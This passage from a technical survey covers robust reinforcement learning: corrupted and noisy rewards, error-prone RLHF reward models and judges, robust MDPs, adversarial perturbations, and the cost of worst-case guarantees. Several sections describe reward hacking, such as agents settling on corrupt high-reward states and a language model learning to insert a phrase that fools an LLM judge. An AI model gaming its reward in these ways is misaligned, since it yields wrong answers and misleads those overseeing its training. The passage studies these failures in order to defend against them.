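*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna et al., 2017) models such cases as a corrupt-reward MDP. Each state $s$ has a true reward between 0 and 1, and a corruption function $C_s$ that maps the true reward to the one the agent observes. In the boat game, the two rewards are equal in most states, but in the lagoon the true reward is 0 and the observed reward is high. The agent sees only observed rewards, but its score is the true reward it collects.

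If rewards can be corrupted in any way, no agent can do well in every world. Corruption can make a world with true rewards $\dot R(s)$ look identical to a mirror world with true rewards $1-\dot R(s)$. An agent behaves the same way in both, so if it collects $G$ over $n$ steps in the first world, it collects $n-G$ in the mirror world. Let $M$ and $m$ be the most and the least that any policy can collect in the first world. The agent falls short of the best policy by $M-G$ in the first world and by $G-m$ in the mirror world. These shortfalls add up to $M-m$, so at least one is half of $M-m$ or more. Every agent's worst-case shortfall is therefore at least half that of the worst possible agent.

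Everitt and colleagues assume that at most $q$ states are corrupt, meaning that their observed rewards are wrong, and that the designers may have made some states safe, such as those in the laboratory. Assuming instead that the true reward is always close to the observed one would give an uncertainty set like the one in the farmer's problem. But they note that this assumption fails in the cases that worry them, because a corrupt state can have the highest observed reward and a true reward of 0.

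That is still not enough for an agent that treats observed rewards as evidence and maximizes its expected true reward. After exploring, it usually settles on the state that looks best. If that state is corrupt, the agent stays there forever, since nothing it sees there contradicts the false reward. Everitt and colleagues prove that such an agent can lose almost all the reward available, even if only two states are corrupt and most others are good.

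### Cross-checking and deliberate randomness

One solution is to let the agent learn about a state's reward from a different state. A robot that gets a false maximum reward in the shower, because water short-circuits its sensor, could ask a person in the kitchen whether showering is useful. Everitt and colleagues call this decoupled feedback. They prove that the agent can learn all the true rewards if it can observe each one either from a safe state or from more than $2q$ different states. In the second case, a majority vote gives the right answer because at most $q$ of the votes can be wrong.

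In ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent observes each state's reward only from that state, so the condition fails if any state may be corrupt. Careful human evaluations made in the laboratory can satisfy it. Watching a person act is less reliable, because the agent learns mostly about states it could soon reach.

The other solution needs no extra information. A quantilising agent explores every state, then picks one at random from all those whose observed reward is at least some threshold $\delta$, and stays there. Suppose that there are $N$ states and at least a share $1-\delta$ of them pass the threshold. At most $q$ of these are corrupt, so the agent's average true reward is at least

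$$\delta\left(1-\frac{q}{(1-\delta)N}\right).$$

The best threshold is $\delta=1-\sqrt{q/N}$, which guarantees $(1-\sqrt{q/N})^2$, or 0.94 out of 1 if one state in a thousand is corrupt. The guarantee is much weaker when good states are rare or the agent cannot stay in one place.

Everitt and colleagues tested this on a grid of 25 tiles. One corrupt tile had an observed reward of 1 and a true reward of 0. One, two or four goal tiles had a reward of 0.9, and the other tiles had a reward of 0.1. The table shows the average true reward per step after a million steps, over 100 runs.

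| Agent | 1 goal | 2 goals | 4 goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 0.009 | 0.031 | 0.009 |
| Q-learning with softmax exploration | 0.035 | 0.074 | 0.111 |
| Quantiliser, threshold 0.2 | 0.378 | 0.594 | 0.738 |
| Quantiliser, threshold 0.5 | 0.133 | 0.621 | 0.666 |
| Quantiliser, threshold 0.8 | 0.049 | 0.504 | 0.765 |

Q-learning found the corrupt tile and stayed on it. Softmax exploration, which chooses actions with higher estimated value more often, helped little because it still favoured that tile. With four goals, a quantiliser should pick a goal four times out of five and earn 0.72 on average, which is close to the experimental results.

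With one goal, all three thresholds admit the same two tiles, so the agent should score 0.45 each time. The scores in the experiment were much lower, which suggests that the agent did not choose evenly between the two tiles, perhaps because it had not yet found the goal.

### Correcting random errors

Corruption is much easier to deal with if it is random. Wang, Liu and Li (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning with Perturbed Rewards*, assume that there are finitely many reward levels and that a true reward of $R_j$ appears as $R_k$ with probability $c_{jk}$. These probabilities form a confusion matrix $C$. If $C$ has an inverse, the agent can replace each observed reward with a corrected one,

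$$\hat R=C^{-1}R,$$

where $R$ lists the reward levels and $\hat R$ lists their replacements. The corrected reward equals the true reward on average.

Suppose the reward levels are 0, 1 and 2, and a faulty sensor reports 60 percent of the 2s as 0 but is otherwise correct. An action that always earns 2 then appears to earn 0.8 on average, less than an action that always earns 1, so the agent learns the wrong policy. The correction leaves observed rewards of 0 and 1 unchanged and replaces 2 with 5. The better action now averages $0.4\times5=2$, its true reward.

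The corrected rewards vary more than the true ones, so learning takes longer. Wang and colleagues prove a bound on the number of samples that a form of Q-learning needs, and this bound grows with $1/\det(C)^2$. With two reward levels, this factor is 1.6 if each level flips 10 percent of the time and 100 if each flips 45 percent of the time.

If $C$ is unknown, the agent can estimate it. For each state-action pair, it takes the most frequently observed reward as the true one and counts how often the others appear. This works only if the true reward for each pair is always the same, since otherwise the agent cannot tell natural variation from errors.

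Wang and colleagues tested the correction on CartPole, where every step gives a reward of 1 and the noise turned some of these rewards into −1. At a high noise level, a deep Q-network scored 17 out of a possible 200 without the correction, 186 when the correction used the true error rates, and 189 when it used estimated ones. The uncorrected score may be so low because, when more than half of the rewards change sign, the average observed reward is negative and the agent learns to drop the pole as soon as possible.

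On five Atari games, the correction with estimated error rates raised PPO's average score by 84.6 percent at a noise level of 0.1 and by 80.8 percent at 0.3. About 70 percent of the gain at 0.3 came from one game, Carnival. The score in Phoenix hardly changed, and in Seaquest it fell from 409 to 262.

*The Distributional Reward Critic Framework for Reinforcement Learning Under Perturbed Rewards* (2024) extends the confusion matrix to continuous rewards. It divides the range of rewards into equal intervals, and the matrix gives the probability that an error moves a reward from one interval to another.

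These methods are consistent with the impossibility result because they assume that errors follow the same probabilities everywhere. A sensor that always reports the maximum reward in the shower breaks this assumption. The agent sees the same false reward every time, so a majority vote selects it.

### Rewards learned from human judgements

Language models often learn from rewards that other models supply. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers to the same prompt, and a neural network called a reward model learns to predict which answer they prefer. The language model then learns to give answers that the reward model scores highly. Here, the prompt is the state and the answer is the action. For mathematics and code, an automatic checker can replace the reward model.

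Some of the human comparisons are wrong. *Provably Robust DPO* (2024) deals with this in direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the language model on the comparisons without a separate reward model. It assumes that every comparison has the same probability $\epsilon$ of pointing the wrong way, which the designer chooses by testing several values. Such errors allow a correction like that of Wang and colleagues. Let $L$ be the training loss if the recorded preference is right, and $L'$ the loss if it is the wrong way round. The combination

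$$\frac{(1-\epsilon)\,L-\epsilon\,L'}{1-2\epsilon}$$

equals, on average, the loss for the correct preference. At $\epsilon=0.2$, the weights are 1.33 and −0.33.

People are more likely to make mistakes when two answers are close in quality. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) therefore estimates a separate error probability for each comparison, using logistic regression on several features, including how strongly the language model favours one answer over the other. After a warm-up phase that trains the error estimator, the method updates the estimator and the language model in turn. If the language model confidently favours the wrong answer, the estimator may treat correct human judgements as errors.

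Automatic checkers and judges also make mistakes. *Noise-corrected GRPO* (El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues, 2025) mentions language-model judges that accept wrong solutions because of phrases such as "Let's solve this step by step", and answer checkers that reject a correct fraction written in a different form. It studies how such errors affect group relative policy optimization (GRPO). This algorithm generates several answers to each prompt, subtracts their average reward from each answer's reward, and divides the result by the standard deviation of the rewards.

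If the checker accepts a wrong answer with probability $\rho^+$ and rejects a correct one with probability $\rho^-$, the average difference in reward between correct and wrong answers shrinks from 1 to $1-\rho^+-\rho^-$. RLHF normally penalizes the model for moving away from the original model, so a smaller difference in reward limits how much it can learn, even with unlimited training. In the formula that El Mansouri and colleagues use, a model that starts with 20 percent correct answers and has a penalty weight of 1 eventually reaches 68 percent with a perfect checker, but only 51 percent with $\rho^+=0.2$ and $\rho^-=0.1$.

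The method estimates the two error rates and corrects the rewards before each update. With existing reward models, the correction improved accuracy by up to 6.7 percentage points on mathematics and 1.5 on code.

Lowering the penalty weight might achieve part of this gain without the correction. If the error rates are the same for all prompts and the algorithm does not divide by the standard deviation, the correction only multiplies the learning signal by a constant, which has the same effect as lowering the penalty weight.

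The correction also assumes that errors are random for a given prompt. This assumption fails for a judge that accepts any solution containing a certain phrase. The language model can learn to include the phrase, which raises the error rate during training.

### Pessimistic scores and shared errors

The penalty for moving away from the original model offers some protection against such exploitation. It is a Kullback–Leibler penalty with the original model as the reference policy $\pi_0$, so the result of Brekelmans and colleagues applies. Suppose $\alpha=0.1$ and the adversary lowers the reward of one answer while raising the reward of all others by 0.07. It can lower the reward by at most 0.04 if the original model gives that answer half the time, and by at most 1.31 if the answer has a probability of one in a million. The penalty therefore guards against larger overestimates on unusual answers,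 where a reward model has probably seen the fewest examples.

Another approach is to train several reward models, perhaps on different samples of the comparisons, and measure uncertainty by how much they disagree. *Reward-Robust RLHF* (Yan and colleagues, 2024) uses a Bayesian ensemble of reward models for this purpose. A simple pessimistic rule gives each answer the lowest of its scores. For example, three models might score an ordinary answer at 7, 8 and 7.5 and a strange one at 12, 4 and 5. The first model alone would favour the strange answer, but the pessimistic rule favours the ordinary one, whose lowest score is 7 rather than 4.

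Each reward model is a candidate reward function, as in the linear program, but taking the lowest score for each answer is more pessimistic than evaluating the whole policy under the worst single model. Suppose a policy gives two answers equally often, and one model scores them 10 and 0 while the other scores them 0 and 10. The policy averages 5 under either model, but the lowest scores average 0. Taking the lowest score for each answer corresponds to a rectangular set, in which the adversary can use a different reward model for each answer.

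Neither rule helps if the models share an error. If all three give a persuasive wrong answer a score of 9 or more, the lowest score is still at least 9, and the wrong answer wins. Shared errors are likely when the models learn from the same comparisons, because they pick up the same human biases.

Adding more models does little to reduce the errors they share. If each model's error has a shared part and an independent part, each with a variance of 1, the error of a single model has a variance of 2. Averaging ten models reduces this to 1.1, and no number of models can bring it below 1. Disagreement between the models does not reveal the shared part, because they all have it. Detecting it requires a source of judgement without the same error, such as careful human evaluation of the highest-scoring answers.

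## How the four types relate and combine

A robot may have a worn motor, a noisy camera and a slightly wrong reward function at the same time, so its designer would like one method that handles all three. For uncertain actions, the designer can rewrite the uncertainty as uncertainty about transition probabilities and then use robust value iteration, which works well. The same approach works less well for rewards, and it fails for observations because the agent no longer knows which state it is in.

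### Altered actions as altered transitions

Suppose that the agent chooses action $a$ in state $s$, but with probability $\alpha$ an adversary takes over and plays action $b$ with probability $\bar\pi(s,b)$. The next state then has the same distribution as in a world without takeovers where action $a$ has the transition probabilities

$$P'(s,a,s')=(1-\alpha)\,P(s,a,s')+\alpha\sum_b\bar\pi(s,b)\,P(s,b,s').$$

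Tessler and colleagues show that their takeover model is a special case of a robust MDP. The uncertainty set contains one transition function $P'$ for every adversary policy $\bar\pi$. The set is convex because any weighted average of two adversary policies is another adversary policy, and s-rectangular because the adversary's choice in one state does not restrict its choice in another.

If rewards depend on the action, they change in the same way, and the same $\bar\pi$ must appear in both formulas. Suppose there are two actions. The first gives a reward of 0 and leads to a state worth 10 after discounting, and the second gives a reward of 5 and leads to a state worth 0. With $\alpha=0.1$, if the agent chooses the first action and the adversary chooses the second, the expected return is $0.9\times10+0.1\times5=9.5$. An adversary that could combine the reward of 0 with the state worth 0 would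 lower this to 9, but taking over the action cannot produce that combination.

At most a share $\alpha$ of the probability moves, so every $P'$ lies within a total-variation distance $\alpha$ of $P$. Liu and colleagues note this close relationship between the two kinds of set. A designer could therefore cover takeovers with a total-variation set, but it would be larger than necessary. In the small example with $p=1$, a takeover in $G$ or $B$ has no effect, since both actions lead back to the start. A total-variation adversary can send the agent from $G$ to $B$, or keep it in $B$. With a budget of 0.1, this lowers the guaranteed return from 4.26 to 4.07.

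The reverse does not hold. Protection against takeovers covers only those changes in the transitions that some available action could cause.

When the adversary blends its action with the agent's, the transition probabilities become $P(s,(1-\alpha)a+\alpha b,\cdot)$, averaged over $b$ if the adversary randomizes. The adversary picks $b$ without seeing $a$, so the same choice applies whichever action the agent takes. The set of possible transition probabilities is therefore s-rectangular but not sa-rectangular, which is why the agent may need to randomize. In the earlier problem with squared actions, an adversary that saw the result of the agent's coin toss would lower the guarantee from 0.81 back to 0.64.

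### Uncertain rewards as uncertain transitions

A planner can also move uncertainty from the rewards to the transitions, by making the last reward part of the state:

1. Replace each state $s$ with pairs $(s,x)$, where $x$ is the reward the agent has just earned.
2. When the agent takes action $a$ in $(s,x)$ and the world moves to $s'$, make the next state $(s',r(s,a,s'))$.
3. Pay the agent $x/\gamma$ in state $(s,x)$. The division makes up for the reward arriving one step late.

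The reward for each state-reward pair is now known, and the adversary's choice of $r$ determines which pair comes next. But the state space is larger. With 100 states and 20 possible reward levels, there are 2,000 pairs.

The conversion also lets the agent see its rewards, which can raise the best guarantee, as it did in the earlier one-state example.

Converting the problem also loses the linearity that made uncertain rewards easy to handle. Without it, the robust Bellman equation needs a rectangular set. Take the two candidate reward functions from the previous section. One gives 1 in $G$ and 0 in $B$, and the other gives 0.2 in $G$ and 0.5 in $B$. The linear program guarantees 1.82. The robust Bellman equation for the converted problem lets the adversary combine the lower reward for $G$ (0.2) with the lower reward for $B$ (0), which reduces the guarantee to 0.95.

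### When rewards and transitions are both uncertain

In the simplest case, each state-action pair has one set of possible rewards and a separate set of possible transition probabilities, and rewards do not depend on the next state. The worst-case value of an action is then its lowest possible reward plus the discounted expected value of the next state under the worst transition probabilities. *Online Robust Reinforcement Learning Through Monte-Carlo Planning* uses this split, with one budget for rewards and another for transitions.

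*Twice Regularized Markov Decision Processes* (2023) also lets the adversary choose rewards and transitions from separate sets. Suppose that in each state the squared changes to the rewards add up to at most $c^2$, and those to the transition probabilities to at most $\beta^2$. The two kinds of damage then add up, and the adversary can lower the value of a state in one step by at most

$$\lVert\pi(s,\cdot)\rVert_2\left(c+\gamma\beta\lVert v\rVert_2\right).$$

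A single penalty can therefore guard against both.

Uncertainty in rewards and transitions is harder to handle when the same cause affects both, as when a storm makes a delivery route slower and more expensive. If the reward depends on the next state, the average reward for an action is $\sum_{s'}P(s,a,s')\,r(s,a,s')$, which multiplies unknown probabilities by unknown rewards.

Grand-Clément shows with a small example what this does to the uncertainty set. An action either stays in the current state or moves to another. In one model it always stays and all rewards are 0. In the other it always moves and earns 1 for moving. The joint set contains these two models and all their weighted averages, so it is convex. If the second model has weight $\lambda$, the action moves with probability $\lambda$ and earns $\lambda$ when it does, for an average reward of $\lambda^2$. The possible pairs of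 average reward and probability of moving therefore form the curve

$$(\lambda^2,\lambda),\qquad 0\le\lambda\le1.$$

This curve is not convex. The midpoint between its ends is $(0.5,0.5)$, but an action that moves half the time earns only 0.25 on average. Planning depends on these average rewards, so results that require a convex s-rectangular set no longer apply.

Even evaluating a fixed policy can be NP-hard. Grand-Clément proves this using the clique problem, the problem of deciding whether a network contains at least $k$ people who all know one another. In his construction, each person is represented by a state. The agent has one action, which moves it from the start to one of these states, where the run effectively ends. The adversary chooses the probability $x_j$ of moving to each person $j$'s state. The reward for that move is the negative of the sum of the probabilities assigned to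 the people $j$ knows.

The agent's average reward is then minus the probability that two people, drawn independently with probabilities $x$, know each other. To minimize this reward, the adversary spreads the probability evenly over the largest group of mutual acquaintances. If that group has $k$ people, both draws pick the same person with probability $1/k$, so the return is $-1+1/k$. The return is −0.67 for a largest group of three and −0.75 for a largest group of four, so computing the worst-case return also solves the clique problem. The joint set here is convex and s-rectangular, and only one step affects the return.

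Most papers avoid the difficulty by assuming that rewards do not depend on the next state. Averaging over next states then leaves the reward unchanged, so a convex joint set of rewards and transitions stays convex. If the set is also compact and s-rectangular, the robust Bellman equation gives the correct answer. The rewards now have to be rectangular too, which was unnecessary when the transitions were known.

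In an ordinary MDP, this assumption does not limit the model, because the planner can replace each reward with its average or create a separate state for each possible transition. Grand-Clément shows that both methods can fail when rewards are uncertain. Averaging can produce the curve above, though it works if the rewards and transitions come from separate sa-rectangular sets. Creating extra states can break links between rewards. Suppose a bet on a fair coin pays 1 either for heads or for tails, and the agent does not know which. The bet is worth 0.5 in both cases. If heads and tails become separate states with independent rewards, the adversary can set both rewards to 0.

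### Why uncertain observations are different

If the policy is fixed, false observations also amount to altered actions. An adversary that shows $\hat s$ when the true state is $s$ replaces the action probabilities $\pi(s,\cdot)$ with $\pi(\hat s,\cdot)$. How much it can change them depends on how strongly the policy reacts to its observations, and a policy that ignores them is unaffected.

No fixed set of transition probabilities describes this well. To cover every policy in the earlier three-state example, the set would have to let the adversary choose any action in any state. The guarantee would then be 0, even though an agent that tosses a coin at every step is sure to get 50.

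Sensor errors can be treated as action perturbations when the policy responds smoothly to its sensors. If no permitted sensor error changes the policy's command by more than 0.1, a guarantee for that policy against action perturbations of up to 0.1 also covers the sensor errors.

A full reduction requires making the observation part of the state, so the new state is a pair $(s,\hat s)$. After the world moves to $s'$, the adversary picks the next observation from $B(s')$, so uncertain observations become uncertain transitions. A robot with 100 possible positions and a sensor that can report any of nine nearby ones has at most 900 such pairs. That number is manageable, but the problem is still difficult because the agent sees only $\hat s$ and no longer the whole state.

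*Optimal Attack and Defense for Reinforcement Learning* (2023) models attacks on states, observations, actions and rewards in a single framework. In all these cases, the attacker's problem is an ordinary MDP, so the attacker can plan an optimal attack in polynomial time. The defending agent faces a partially observable game, and finding its best policy is NP-hard. In many cases, however, an algorithm can find the best memoryless defence in polynomial time.

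### Robust POMDPs

A robust POMDP combines a partly hidden state with uncertain transition probabilities. *Solving Robust POMDPs with ω-regular Objectives via Partially Observable Stochastic Games* (Latha, Reji and colleagues, 2026) studies a version in which the adversary may also have a limited view of the state. At each step, the agent chooses an action based on its observations so far, and the adversary then chooses the transition probabilities.

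Latha and colleagues prove that robust POMDPs are equivalent to partially observable stochastic games if the uncertainty set is sa-rectangular and has finitely many corners. To turn a robust POMDP into a game, they let the adversary pick a corner of the set after each of the agent's actions. The adversary can reach every other point by randomizing. For example, if an action succeeds with probability between 0.6 and 1, picking each end half the time gives 0.8. They also translate games back into robust POMDPs, so known results about how hard the games are to solve apply to robust POMDPs too.

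These results concern goals such as reaching a target or avoiding a forbidden state forever. The problem is to decide whether the agent can achieve its goal with at least a given probability, whatever the adversary does. If both sides see the full state, the problem is in NP ∩ coNP, so both "yes" and "no" answers have proofs that a computer can check quickly. If the agent sees only part of the state, the problem is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can answer it correctly in every case. Deciding whether the agent can avoid a forbidden state on every possible run is easier. This takes linear time with full observation, but no polynomial-time algorithm exists with partial observation.

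Discounted returns are easier to handle, because the planner can ignore the distant future. At $\gamma=0.9$, rewards after the first 44 steps contribute less than one percent of the maximum possible return. A planner can therefore approximate the best guarantee by solving a finite problem, though the number of possible histories grows exponentially with the number of steps.

### Does training against one type protect against another?

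Protection against one type of uncertainty need not carry over to another. In the small example, a policy that always plays $a_1$ is immune to any sensor fault but earns nothing if $p=0$. Switching to $a_2$ in $G$ and $B$ leaves the policy equally sensitive to changes in $p$ but makes it vulnerable to the sensor fault described earlier.

Robustness to one type of uncertainty is likely to partly carry over to another when the two have similar effects. Tessler and colleagues note that extra weight affects a robot like a force opposing its motion, which may be why their action-robust policies coped with changed body masses. They also suggest that action-robust training acts as a general regularizer, since it often improved the natural return. If so, a method could help against disturbances largely unrelated to the one it was designed for.

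The broadest evidence comes from *RobustRLlib* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026), which tested 17 robust algorithms under 273 combinations of disturbance type and strength. On average, the robust algorithms did better than standard ones, but both did much worse as the disturbances grew. The type of disturbance an algorithm was designed for did not reliably predict where it did best, so a method may help against other types and do little against its intended one.

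In *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning*, Wibowo, Santos and colleagues (2026) changed one component of a small grid world at a time while three standard algorithms were learning. The ranking of the algorithms depended on which component changed. Since none of the three was designed to be robust, the experiment is more informative about ordinary learning than about robust training. Wibowo and colleagues also reviewed a selection of published studies and found none that tested changes in how the agent observes the state or how its actions are carried out.

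A very large uncertainty set over transitions is not a general solution either. Ding and colleagues prove this for hidden causes like the one in their driving example. They construct problems with $T$ steps and rewards between 0 and 1 in which the policy from an ordinary robust MDP falls at least $T/8$ short of the best guarantee, whatever the radius of its total-variation set.

Designers can instead train against several disturbances. *RobustVLA* (2025) does this for models that control robots from camera images and written instructions. It uses five image disturbances, including rotation and blocked views, and three action disturbances.

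Testing each disturbance separately may not be enough. Suppose a robot stays upright as long as its motor command is off by less than 0.15. It can withstand either a sensor error that shifts the command by 0.1 or a motor error of the same size, but it falls if both push the same way. Disturbances can also do less harm together than the sum of their separate effects. In the small example, an agent that always plays $a_1$ loses about 0.47 from takeovers with $\alpha=0.1$ and 0.95 from lowering $p$ from 1 to 0.8, but only 1.23 from both together.

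### The four types compared

The table assumes that the designer knows the uncertainty set and wants the best worst-case return.

| | Transitions | Actions | Observations | Rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the adversary changes | How the world responds | The action carried out | What the agent sees | What each move pays |
| What the agent knows | The true state, but not the exact transition probabilities | The true state and the normal effect of each action | The transition probabilities and rewards, but not the true state | The true state and the transition probabilities |
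| Does it need memory? | Not if the set is sa-rectangular, or s-rectangular and convex | Not if the adversary acts anew at every step, but memory helps against lasting faults | Often | Only if it sees its rewards and the set is not convex |
| Is some memoryless policy optimal? | Yes, under the same conditions | Yes for new faults at every step, but it may have to randomize if actions are blended | Not in general | Yes if the agent does not see its rewards, but the policy may depend on the starting state |
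| How hard is planning? | Polynomial time for sa-rectangular sets and a fixed discount factor, NP-hard in general | Close to ordinary planning for takeovers, a small game in every state for blended actions | NP-hard, although finding the worst attack on a fixed memoryless policy is easy | A linear program if the set is a list or linear inequalities describe it |
| Usual algorithms | Robust value iteration, robust Q-learning, training over many simulators | Two-player policy iteration, actor-critic training with an adversary, worst-case critics | Smoothness penalties, learned adversaries, worst-case critics, belief-based planning | Linear programming, policy penalties, reward correction, several reward models |

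## Conservatism and the cost of worst-case guarantees

Protecting an agent against any of the four kinds of uncertainty can lower its return when nothing goes wrong. Conservatism is the performance a policy loses in likely conditions because it guards against unlikely ones.

In the small example, suppose the nominal value of $p$ is 0.8 and the uncertainty set runs from 0.4 to 1. Always playing $a_1$ earns 3.79 under the nominal model and 1.89 in the worst case, while tossing a coin earns 2.37 in every model. The coin toss raises the worst-case return by 0.47 and lowers the nominal return by 1.42. If $p$ could only be 0.8 or 0.4, the coin toss would have the higher average return only when the probability that $p$ is 0.4 exceeded 75 percent.

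Robustness lowers natural return only when it changes what the agent does, so a low guarantee does not by itself make a policy conservative. With $p=1$, takeovers at $\alpha=0.1$ reduce the guaranteed return from 4.74 to 4.26, but the best policy is still to play $a_1$ every time, so the agent loses nothing when no takeovers happen.

### Three sources of conservatism

One source of conservatism is an uncertainty set that is too large. In the example, the best policy is the same for any radius up to 0.3 around the nominal value. With a radius of 0.4, the agent loses 1.42, and it gains nothing from the larger radius if the true value always stays within 0.3 of the nominal one.

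Another source of conservatism is an adversary that can act everywhere at once. Suppose a courier makes ten deliveries that pay 1 each, and a road closure halves the payment for a delivery. If the adversary can close the road for every delivery, the courier is guaranteed only 5. If it can do so at most twice, the courier is guaranteed 9. If another job pays 7 for certain, the courier should take it in the first case but not in the second.

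*Time-Constrained Robust MDPs* (2024) notes that sa-rectangular sets let the adversary change the environment drastically from one step to the next. It also notes that algorithms based on robust value iteration tend to produce very conservative policies even when the problem is not sa-rectangular.

The worst-case objective can also cause excessive conservatism. It ignores how likely each model is, so a designer may give up performance in nearly every case to improve a very unlikely one, as Rigter (2022) points out in *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning*. Suppose there are 100 equally likely models. A bold policy earns 10 in 99 of them and 4 in the last, while a cautious policy earns 5 in all of them. The cautious policy scores higher under the worst-case objective, although the bold one earns twice as much in 99 of the models.

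### What robust training costs in experiments

In Zhang and colleagues' 2021 experiments with learned adversaries, SA-PPO's smoothness penalty cut the return without attacks on HalfCheetah from 7,117 to 3,632, but raised the lowest return under attack from −660 to 3,028. The attacks could shift each rescaled sensor reading by up to 0.15.

Whether this trade-off is worthwhile depends on how often attacks happen. If a share $q$ of runs faces the strongest attack and the rest face none, the average return is $7{,}117-7{,}777q$ for ordinary PPO and $3{,}632-604q$ for SA-PPO. The two are equal at $q=0.49$. The last column of the table gives this break-even share for each method.

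| Method | Natural return | Lowest return under attack | Attacked runs needed to match PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 7,117 | −660 | – |
| Naive adversarial training | 5,241 | 447 | 63% |
| SA-PPO | 3,632 | 3,028 | 49% |
| ATLA | 5,417 | 2,170 | 38% |
| ATLA with memory | 5,766 | 2,485 | 30% |
| ATLA with memory and smoothness penalty | 6,157 | 4,806 | 15% |

The method in the last row beats SA-PPO both with and without attacks, which means that much of SA-PPO's loss was avoidable. That method's loss of 960 may be avoidable too, since nobody knows the best possible combination of natural return and return under attack on this task.

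SA-PPO performed worse than PPO against milder disturbances. Under random sensor noise of the same maximum size, PPO still achieved a return of 5,486, compared with 3,619 for SA-PPO. SA-PPO did better only against attacks designed to exploit the policy more effectively. These figures come from a single agent per method, so differences in natural return may partly reflect luck in training.

The change in natural return also varied greatly between robots. Compared with PPO, SA-PPO's natural return was 25 percent lower on Ant, about the same on Walker2d and 17 percent higher on Hopper. But the result depends on the penalty weight. The largest weight tested on Hopper cut natural return to 1,436, less than half of PPO's.

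Robust training can raise natural return as well as lower it. In the 2020 experiments, SA-PPO's natural return on Humanoid was about a quarter higher than PPO's. Humanoid has 376 state variables and is hard to train, and the smoothness penalty seems to have helped PPO learn the task itself. PPO's return also varied more between runs, with a standard deviation of 1,074, compared with 26 for SA-PPO.

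Such results are consistent with a trade-off between robustness and natural return. No policy can achieve a higher return under the nominal model than the optimal policy for that model, so if robust training raises the natural return, ordinary training had not found the optimal policy. The difference in return between a robust agent and an ordinarily trained one therefore combines the loss from caution with any benefit to learning, and it can understate the loss.

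### Sizing the set from data

A designer who has data can make the uncertainty set just large enough to contain the true model with a stated probability. Suppose the agent has played $a_1$ ten times and reached $G$ eight times. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on sampling error, implies with 95 percent confidence that $p$ is at least

$$0.8-\sqrt{\frac{\ln 20}{2\times10}}\approx0.41.$$

The set still includes values below 0.5, so the robust policy is to toss a coin. After 16 successes in 20 tries, the lower limit rises to 0.53. The robust policy is then also to always play $a_1$, so robustness no longer reduces the expected reward.

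Hoeffding's inequality is loose for small samples. An exact calculation for the ten tries gives a lower limit of 0.49, which is still below one half.

A Bayesian set also uses what the designer believed before seeing the data. If the designer initially considered all values of $p$ equally likely, then after eight successes in ten tries $p$ exceeds 0.53 with probability 95 percent, which is enough to justify always playing $a_1$. The extra confidence comes from the prior belief, so the guarantee is only as reliable as that belief.

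Even a carefully sized set can be too conservative when many estimates matter at once. Suppose a policy's return is the average of 100 unknown probabilities, and the designer has 100 independent observations of each. Hoeffding's inequality requires a margin of 0.19 for each probability to ensure with 95 percent confidence that all 100 lower limits hold. A rectangular set lets the adversary lower every probability by its full margin, which reduces the guaranteed average by 0.19. But sampling errors largely cancel out in the average, so applying the same inequality directly to it requires a margin of only 0.012.

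The designer in this example wants a return that the policy achieves with 95 percent probability. Building a set that contains the true model with that probability is an indirect way to get it. Percentile optimization maximizes such a return directly, which avoids the excess caution, but Benyamine and colleagues list it as NP-hard, both when one model applies throughout and when a new model is drawn at every step.

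Confidence levels of this kind account only for sampling error. If a robot's friction changes after the designer collects the data, the true model may lie outside the uncertainty set, no matter how many observations the designer used to build it.

### Limiting how often the adversary may strike

The courier's guarantee rose from 5 to 9 when the adversary could close only two roads. Grand-Clément describes a general version of this limit, called "Lightning Does Not Strike Twice". After seeing each action, the adversary may replace the nominal transition probabilities with others from the uncertainty set, up to a fixed number of times per run.

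To plan against such an adversary, one adds the number of strikes it has left, $b$, to the state. The values then satisfy

$$v(s,b)=\max_a\min\left\{\begin{array}{l}\displaystyle\sum_{s'}\hat P(s,a,s')\left[r(s,a,s')+\gamma v(s',b)\right],\\[2ex]\displaystyle\min_{P\in\mathcal P_{s,a}}\sum_{s'}P(s')\left[r(s,a,s')+\gamma v(s',b-1)\right].\end{array}\right.$$

The upper line gives the value if the adversary does not strike, and the lower line gives the value if it does. At $b=0$ only the upper line applies. With a limit of $K$ strikes, the planner needs $K+1$ values per state, so the problem is only slightly larger than an ordinary robust MDP. Some deterministic policy is optimal, though its action in a state may depend on how many strikes are left.

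In the small example with $p=1$, suppose each strike sends the agent from the start to $B$. The guarantee is 3.84 if the adversary has one strike, 3.11 if it has two, and 0 if its strikes are unlimited. The adversary strikes as early as it can because discounting makes early rewards worth more.

To apply this policy, the agent must know how many strikes have already happened. If the nominal value is $p=1$, landing in $B$ after playing $a_1$ can only result from a strike, but if it is 0.8, the agent may have landed there by chance. Grand-Clément calls the need for this knowledge a significant departure from ordinary robust MDPs, where the agent sees only states and actions.

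The limit on the number of strikes may also be too low. Once the adversary has used its last permitted strike, the agent follows the nominal policy and has no protection against another. A third road closure lowers the courier's return only from 9 to 8.5, but one more gust could destroy a robot that has just returned to a fast route along a cliff.

A more general version, the k-rectangular set, lets the adversary's remaining choices depend on what it has done so far. For any group of states, at most $k$ different sets of remaining choices can arise. An s-rectangular set has $k=1$, because past choices never restrict later ones, and a set that limits the adversary to two strikes has $k=3$. The planner needs at most $k$ values per state. This works well if $k$ is small, but some simple-looking sets have a very large $k$. The method also requires that a run visit each state at most once, and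 it is unclear how to extend it to runs without a fixed end.

### Factors and gradual change

Other uncertainty sets restrict the adversary by linking its choices. In an r-rectangular set, a few uncertain factors, such as the weather, determine all the transitions. *Robust Markov Decision Process* (2018) compared an r-rectangular set with an s-rectangular set that had the same uncertainty budget. The worst-case return of the nominal policy was always higher under the r-rectangular set. The two robust policies performed about equally well under the nominal model, but when the transition probabilities varied randomly around their nominal values, the r-rectangular policy did better in every simulation, at all three perturbation sizes.

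These results are compatible with the earlier theorem that a factor-based set gives the same guarantee as the smallest sa-rectangular set containing it, if rewards do not depend on the next state. The simulations compared the factor-based set with a different rectangular set. The factor-based set did better because its shape rules out some harmful transition probabilities, not because it links states. A designer who knows the factors could therefore build the smallest sa-rectangular set containing the factor-based one and get an equally good policy.

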